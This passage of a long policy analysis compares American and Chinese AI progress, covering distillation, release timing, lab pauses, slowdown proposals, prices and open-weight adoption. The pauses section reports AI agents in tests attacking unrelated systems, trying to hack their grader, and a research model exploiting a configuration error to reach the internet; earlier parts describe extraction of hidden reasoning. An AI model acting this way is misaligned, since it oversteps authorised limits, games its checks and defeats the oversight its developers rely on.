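Epoch's index also gives weak evidence that distillation wasn't the main reason for the catch-up. If it were, the lag should have shrunk as the distillation campaigns grew. Instead, the average lag rose from 5.1 months for the three American levels that Chinese models matched in 2025 to 7.2 months for the five they matched in 2026. (The averages given with the table of lags, which showed the lag shortening, were wrong.) Distillation could still have had a substantial effect, because the growing American advantage in compute may have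 hidden its benefit.

Distillation also saves less compute than one might expect. If Lambert's rate applies to the September exchanges, they contained 1.8 to 4.8 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so generating that much text with a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take only 2 to 5 percent of the compute used to pretrain V4 Pro. The saving in chips would be larger, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. The main benefit is that a better model wrote the text or graded the answers. Distillation is therefore a useful shortcut in post-training but a poor substitute for a large pretraining run.

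This fits Kyle Chan's view that defences against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power slow the next generation. The division isn't strict, since developers can also put distilled text into pretraining data, and the defences reportedly delayed a new flagship model, Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

### Defences and proposed penalties

Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together. It also uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts and asks some users to prove their identity. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1, new accounts can't edit the conversation that precedes that reasoning, which was a common way to make Claude reveal it. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against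 GPT-6.2 Astra.

These changes protect the reasoning, which OpenAI's study suggests is the most valuable part. They do much less to stop a developer from collecting ordinary answers or asking for grades. Developers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. When customers use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the provider's privacy promises may prevent the company that made the model from seeing the requests.

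The defences also have drawbacks for honest users. Toner warns that they will flag legitimate customers. O’Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong.

The US government has accused Chinese companies of distillation more often than it has punished them. In April the White House science office issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to help American companies defend themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. People then expected the Commerce Department to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department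 had not done so by mid-October. On 22 October two House members introduced a milder bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks with industry and write voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defence package. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because developers need advanced chips to exploit the outputs. But training on all 190 million exchanges would take at most about a seventh of the compute for V4 Pro's pretraining. So the bills would probably do more to slow the next generation of Chinese models than to stop Chinese developers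 from learning from American ones.

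## What sets the pace inside the American laboratories

American laboratories time their releases mainly against each other. China matters more in their arguments about slowing down than in their choice of release dates. The leader's speed affects the lead because it determines how many months a given gap in capability amounts to, and in the second half of 2026 the leaders began to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training, and Anthropic postponed its next large run until January. These pauses lasted only weeks, and the lead over China is six or seven months. But Anthropic's chief executive now wants a slowdown that could last longer than that lead.

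### Seven weeks in first place

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a new model took first place 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was 48 days. All 17 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The leading company changed nine times, and the other eight times OpenAI replaced its own model. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Company in first place | From | Days in first place | Models that held it |
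|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 2 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still first on 1 September | 1 |

OpenAI held first place for about 80 percent of the time before Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. It took the lead back from Google after 16 days in 2025 and again after 23 days, the two shortest stays in first place in the series. OpenAI can't have built a frontier model in three weeks, so it must have had each model nearly ready, and Google's launches can have affected only the release dates. Three of the 17 new leaders beat the previous one by less than half a point, well inside the margin of error.

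OpenAI also hurried when it was ahead, replacing GPT-5.3 Codex after 28 days although no rival model had passed it. But GPT-5.3 Codex led Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on the same day, by only 1.2 points, or about a month of progress.

The American lead depends on fewer companies than the number of American laboratories suggests. These were the best models of six developers on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3:

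| Developer | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 |

Kimi K3 scored higher than anything from Google, Meta or xAI. The American lead that day would have been about three weeks shorter without Anthropic, and there would have been no lead if OpenAI were excluded too. Google has since caught up. Its own figures, which TecAdmin compiled, put Gemini 4 Neon third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

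### Did Chinese launches move American dates?

If competition from China affected when American laboratories released models, a new leading American model should appear sooner than usual after a strong Chinese launch. At first sight, the data fit this prediction. Between January 2025 and May 2026, Chinese laboratories set a record for Chinese models on Epoch's index 11 times. The median wait from one of these records to the next leading American model was 13 days, compared with about 24 days from a random date in the same period.

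An American laboratory could have responded to a Chinese launch by bringing forward a model that was already finished, or Chinese laboratories could have launched early to get attention before an American release they expected. The second explanation looks more likely, because the Chinese models that caused the most alarm were followed by the longest waits for a new leading model. After DeepSeek-R1, 70 days passed before any model took first place from OpenAI's o1. After Kimi K3, which BNN Bloomberg reports surprised Silicon Valley, no new leader had appeared by 1 September, 47 days later, though a pause at OpenAI in August may have contributed. The sample is only eleven launches, and three of the waits ended with the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

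Prices are better evidence that the American laboratories watch each other. On 9 November, Anthropic cut the price of its flagship from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20 percent below its predecessor's. Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November at $1.50 and $4.50, but neither American company set prices close to those.

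When executives explain the drawbacks of a pause, they talk mostly about rival laboratories. OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as the sceptical blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Executives cite China when explaining why they won't stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

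American laboratories also guard their models against each other. In August OpenAI told SpaceX it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December, after SpaceX accepted stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

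### Paying for the next run

A better model brings in customers. Their money, along with funding from investors who expect future returns, pays for the next model's chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $4 billion to $12 billion in two years, and a laboratory whose income stopped growing could not stay at the frontier for long.

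Investors are currently willing to fund the American laboratories. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest stock market debut ever, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is about four fifths of what Goldman Sachs expected China's four largest technology companies to spend on all capital investment this year, and about one and a half times the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years, according to Brookings. The money would buy about two million of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, not counting the cost of buildings or electricity.

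The money also creates pressure to keep releasing models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the need for capital has led developers to publicise a stream of new models with marginal improvements, and that few other industries would tolerate their ratio of debt to income. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said when the state sued OpenAI in November that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim, which has not yet been tested in court.

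### Models that do part of the research

The laboratories now use their models to build better ones, which could let the leaders extend their lead. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does the work and people supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure.

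OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. They also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

A simple formula limits what a 26 percent share can do. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people would, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

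S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The overall speedup, S, depends far more on f, the share of the work Claude does, than on s, how many times faster it does that share. With f = 0.26 and s = 5, S is 1.26. Even if Claude did its share instantly, S would be only 1.35, because people would have to do the other 74 percent at their usual speed. With f = 0.9, the limit would be 10.

If research were the only source of progress, a 1.35-fold speed-up in research would raise American progress on Epoch's index from 14 points a year to about 19. If Chinese laboratories stayed at 14, the gap would widen by 5 points, or about three months, each year. This estimate is probably too high. Claude may lead some work that nobody would have done otherwise, and most new ideas need experiments, which require chips however fast the ideas come. Chinese laboratories can also use their own AI agents.

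In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement and says it is starting to happen across the industry.

Public scores up to June show no acceleration. The best score on Epoch's index rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Laboratories were adding compute throughout, so if AI research had made a large extra contribution, the rate should have risen. However, the scores stop on 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra, so they provide little evidence about a change that began in the summer. Amodei also has access to models that Epoch doesn't.

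A self-sustaining speed-up would need each generation of models to shorten the wait for the next one without more people or chips. Nobody has shown that this is happening. Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet build its own successor, though he thinks it may be able to soon. Fist, Khan and colleagues say, with reservations, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support. In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

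### Pauses, delays and a government order

| When (2026) | Who | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | Until June |
| June | Anthropic, under a government order | All access to its Fable and Mythos models | Until July |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
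| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

The summer pauses followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, running in a cybersecurity test, attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, and it paused the training environments it considered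 riskier.

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October in offline environments. The news came out only on 24 October. The Wall Street Journal had meanwhile reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

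OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, which is half of a typical stay in first place but only about an eighth of the six-to-seven-month lead over China. A pause at one company shortens the American lead by no more than that company's margin over the next American laboratory. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began.

In June the Commerce Department required licences for foreign users of Anthropic's two strongest models, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic, then the leading company, couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. The department was reportedly concerned about hacking, since Anthropic had said that an earlier version of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system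 and browser. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training models, and Claude Fable 5 stayed first on Epoch's index while customers couldn't use it.

Amodei says Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. That fits an estimate by the blogger scaling01, which implied that Anthropic reached Mythos Preview's level about two months before any public model did.

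Anthropic's delay to January is the most deliberate of the factors slowing the laboratories. Amodei says Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller experiments continue, which will recover some of the lost time. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

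Protecting the weights also protects the lead, because if someone stole the weights of the best American model, their lag would immediately fall to zero. A six-week delay to prevent that could be worthwhile even for somebody who cares only about staying ahead of China.

The Tech Trenches blogger questions how much Anthropic gave up by delaying the run. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run start, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its products stayed on schedule, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying that day. But the blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

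The delay will make the Chinese lag in 2027 harder to interpret. If Anthropic's next model comes out later, the measured lag will shrink, while the American restrictions on rented chips should lengthen it. A stable lag could therefore hide an effect of the restrictions.

### How much slowing the lead could cover

Amodei's September essay argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if laboratories spent the time on alignment. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier laboratory, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Musk did too, but he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to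 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If the laboratories withheld new capabilities, the lag measured from public models would shrink while the real lead stayed the same.

Amodei's own figure for the lead is shorter than the time he wants. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his November essay, where he says that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

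Suppose the lead is L months, American laboratories slow to a fraction k of their normal speed, and Chinese laboratories continue at a fraction f of theirs. The lead disappears after L / (f − k) months. By then the slowdown has delayed American models by

time bought = L × (1 − k) / (f − k)

If China continues at full speed (f = 1), the time gained is exactly L, however much the Americans slow down. The table assumes that American laboratories run at half speed.

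| Chinese speed | Time bought with a 7-month lead | Time bought with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 14 months | 24 months |
| Half or less | no limit | no limit |

So a slowdown of a year or two would require either a lead at the top of Amodei's range or a slowdown in China too. How fast Chinese laboratories would advance without an American leader to follow matters at least as much as the size of the lead, and there is little direct evidence on it. They would no longer learn from American laboratories which ideas work, or be able to distil from ever better American models, but they have also developed their own methods.

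The two sides of the slowdown debate make different assumptions about the American lead. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, mainly because he doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also considers China too far behind for a slowdown to cost the United States its lead. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His position makes sense if China would continue at full speed and even a short period behind would be decisive, but he has not given a figure for the lead.

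Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead while slowing AI development. He supports limits on chips and chipmaking tools for China, stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the formula, these measures reduce f. They also make the third step of his plan harder, because China would have to cooperate with a country that was withholding chips from it. The Global Times has called the proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

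Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a different objection. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreed limit could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by asking for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A new leader has emerged about every seven weeks, so the proposed wait could leave laboratories doing research with models one or two releases old.

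OpenAI prefers an agreement between laboratories, with limits that rise as safety methods improve. It would set them partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

where the loss for each token is −ln p, and p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures over time. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still improve its models a great deal in post-training.

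Neither an American law nor an agreement between American companies would bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its new AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. At present, each government would have to take the other's word that its laboratories had slowed down.

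## Who uses the models: prices, open weights, and government and military buyers

Laboratories use revenue from customers to train their next models, so those that sell the most may end up with the best ones. The United States is far ahead in revenue, since China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Chinese models lead in downloads of open-weight models, and since late April they have received more traffic than American ones on a popular service for developers. But people can run an open-weight model without paying the company that made it, so this use brings Chinese laboratories little money.

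### What the usage figures count

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads don't measure how often anyone runs a model.

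The other common source is OpenRouter, an American service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). The share varies a lot from week to week. In February 2026 Chinese models had 6 to 13 percent, according to CNBC figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

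Two reports on the same week, 5 to 11 October, give very different pictures of the American share:

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 48% | 40.3% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) |
| Tokens | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) |

The first row comes from Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) and the second from Global Times. The token totals leave out 39 percent of the week's 172 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) describes a later week's totals as those of six Chinese models and three American ones, so the totals here also seem to cover only the nine most-used models. If so, the American share of all tokens in October could have been anywhere from 11 to 50 percent. Since then DeepSeek has pulled further ahead. Its latest V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion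 tokens in one week, more than the next nine models combined, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

OpenRouter also counts free use. Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* lists a free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash as the third most-used model, with 13.7 trillion tokens.

OpenRouter's figures understate the use of Chinese models because they leave out models that companies run on their own machines. The committees warn that the figures could "drastically understate" it for this reason. But the figures also overstate Chinese use in another way, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, and ChatGPT's subscribers and companies that buy directly from Anthropic aren't counted. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 percent of the tokens that Americans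 requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Those customers are probably not typical of American users.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80 percent of start-ups that pitch with open-weight models use Chinese ones, according to the newsletter Memorandum. His estimate is often misquoted as applying to all American start-ups. In a survey by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate that 40 percent of start-ups use Chinese models, though the two groups aren't the same.

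The House investigation has better evidence about individual companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb says that its AI still "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, which establishes only a minimum total of $125,000. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

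### Prices per token and per finished job

These are list prices in dollars per million tokens. I have converted Tencent's from yuan.

| Model | Country | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | China | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Hunyuan 4 | China | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 0.15 | 0.60 |

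The fairest comparison is between flagship models, where Qwen4-Max costs between a fifth and a ninth as much as Claude Fable 5.2. The committees' figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much is based on models of different sizes. American companies also sell cheaper models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens in October, less than Moonshot's K3 cost at its launch.

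Customers often pay less than the list price because sellers discount input that their servers have already processed. With that discount and competition among more than 40 sellers, the average input price of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter is under one cent per million tokens, about a sixteenth of DeepSeek's list price.

A buyer who wants finished work should compare a different number:

cost per finished job = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ s

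where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an example from a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews. An agent that gets each step right 85 percent of the time finishes 0.85²⁰ ≈ 3.9 percent of its jobs. At 95 percent a step it finishes 36 percent. The weaker agent needs about nine times as many attempts, so it saves money only if each attempt costs less than a ninth as much. If Qwen4-Max were the weaker agent and Fable 5.2 the stronger one, and both used the same number of tokens, Fable would be slightly cheaper per finished job. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. On a job with one or two steps, the cheaper model wins easily.

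CAISI, which has the best cost measurements, found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's in 2025 but found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on most benchmarks in 2026. All of these models are older than the ones in the table. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max costs about 60 percent less per task than its predecessor and uses 35 percent fewer tokens. Alibaba measured the saving on its own benchmark, and most of it would have to come from a lower price per token.

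Tools also help cheaper models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 36.8. With search and code execution, Opus 5 scores 63.6 and V4.1 Flash scores 63.9. Many business tasks let a model look things up, so buyers may notice much less of the American lead than tests without tools suggest.

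### Why Chinese laboratories gave their weights away

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their weights before the state encouraged them to. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, its product director, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a company's servers. An American bank that wouldn't send its data to Beijing may still run a Chinese model on its own machines.

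Cheung and Wang also attribute openness to the shortage of chips. When a laboratory publishes a model, outside developers improve it and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Other companies supply the chips to run it, which matters a great deal to a laboratory that has few. Open weights let Chinese banks, ministries and the army run the models offline on secret data.

The government has supported this with policy. The State Council called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and in July 29 countries joined a Chinese-led organisation that offers developing countries access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will also accept China's technical standards. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that state support has played a substantial role but isn't guaranteed to continue, and that the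 companies' business strategies may not be viable in the long run.

A developer that releases open weights has to compete with everyone else who hosts its model. If 40 companies sell V4.1 Flash, the price falls towards the cost of running it, and DeepSeek earns nothing from the other 39 companies' sales. Some newer licences therefore require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

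Alibaba has gone further and closed its best models. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was its first major model without open weights, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). In January, Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company between engineers who favoured full release and managers who were more interested in API revenue. In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would have been a first for the Max series. Three months later, it released Qwen4-Max without open weights and promised only smaller open versions.

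Alibaba hasn't given a reason, but the most likely one is revenue. It aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40 percent a year, and customers can get Qwen4-Max only from Alibaba. Pressure from Beijing is another possibility. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed a system in which the most sensitive models would stay closed. But Alibaba made its August promise after those meetings, and MiniMax still plans to publish M4's weights. The revenue motive may apply to other companies with cloud businesses, but much less to a start-up that relies on other companies' chips.

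### Did American restrictions create China's open ecosystem?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues tested whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks, which are developers' own copies of a project, on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared the counts in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

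Their main estimate is a difference in differences. For projects related to language models, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group:

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

They then repeated the calculation for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted that result too. This removes the effect of anything that made Chinese developers more active in general during those weeks, such as the end of a holiday. The increase was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

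The method has a serious problem, because the researchers didn't know where the developers were. They assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and if the researchers used those hours unchanged, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the New York morning. It would also cover 18 hours of the day, against 6 for the American group. That threefold difference in hours can't by itself explain the twelvefold difference in the increase, but some of the "Chinese" increase could easily be Indian or European.

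The other problem is that DeepSeek released V3 within weeks of the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model would lead to more forks with or without them. Subtracting the change in unrelated projects doesn't fix this, because V3 affected language-model projects in particular.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on efficient computing grew relative to American research after 2022. But they compared numbers of papers, so growth in Chinese AI research as a whole would have the same effect. They claim only an association, which is all the evidence supports. China's policy of encouraging open source also predates the chip controls, and Li attributes Z.ai's change of mind to R1. The controls probably made openness more attractive, but the study can't show by how much.

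### How use could improve the next model

Use can feed back into capability in three ways: through revenue, through data and through developers' habits. Open weights weaken the first two.

When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba receives no payment and can't see which answers customers rejected. Companies that sell closed services receive payments and, where the privacy terms allow, records of what users ask. Airbnb may learn more from its use of Qwen than Alibaba does. Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and has since helped to train SpaceX's own Grok models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX may therefore benefit from the experience Cursor gained with a Chinese model.

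A better argument for openness is that developers get used to building on a lab's models. They have made more than 100,000 variations on Qwen. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions fine-tuned by outsiders often match or beat the official release on a public leaderboard, but that small models gained most and large models least. The original lab can study these improvements, but they do little for a flagship.

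According to Jordamøn's summary, *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which open models lead developers to Chinese cloud services. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, makes a similar argument. Alibaba has reported triple-digit growth in revenue from AI cloud products for nine quarters in a row. This fits the argument, but the growth could also come from Chinese customers who never used an open model. The lock-in looks weak in the American cases. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

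The Business Times reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Lea, who calculated that Chinese models were only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, blames low margins on token sales and a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. ByteDance's Doubao earns the most among Chinese AI apps, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are free. Lea thinks the industry will become profitable only if weaker companies drop out and prices become more rational.

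A laboratory can keep building good models at a loss as long as somebody covers the losses. Alibaba and Tencent can use profits from their other businesses, and the House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing keep other developers going. American laboratories also rely on outside money, but investors will give them much more, as Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing shows. If Chinese investors lose patience before 2030, the smaller laboratories, which make several of China's best models, will be the first to have to cut training.

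### What military and government records can prove

The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts, and that Anthropic challenged the designation on 9 March. Grogan says officials didn't want a company's usage policies to determine what the government could do with AI. Less than four months after the designation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index, so a country can have the top-ranked model without its armed forces using it.

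Grogan argues that governments should prefer open-weight models because no supplier can withdraw them. He also claims that open models have already matched the commercial frontier. The evidence on the lag contradicts this, but his argument about control doesn't depend on that claim. Chinese officials have the same reason to favour open weights.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched the procurement site of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Over six months they found dozens of documents that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or 4.5 million in six months, so if "dozens" means fewer than 100, DeepSeek appeared in fewer than one notice in 45,000. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*,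 from CSET at Georgetown University, found that state-owned companies lead in the PLA's AI purchases overall, so DeepSeek tools may be an exception.

Reuters examined similar records and found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's chips, but could not verify all the tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Tenders show what a unit wanted to buy and awards show which supplier it chose, but neither shows that soldiers use the tool or that it works. The records also don't show that DeepSeek took part, because anyone can build on its published weights. The most secret purchases presumably never appear on a public site, so the records can't measure total adoption.

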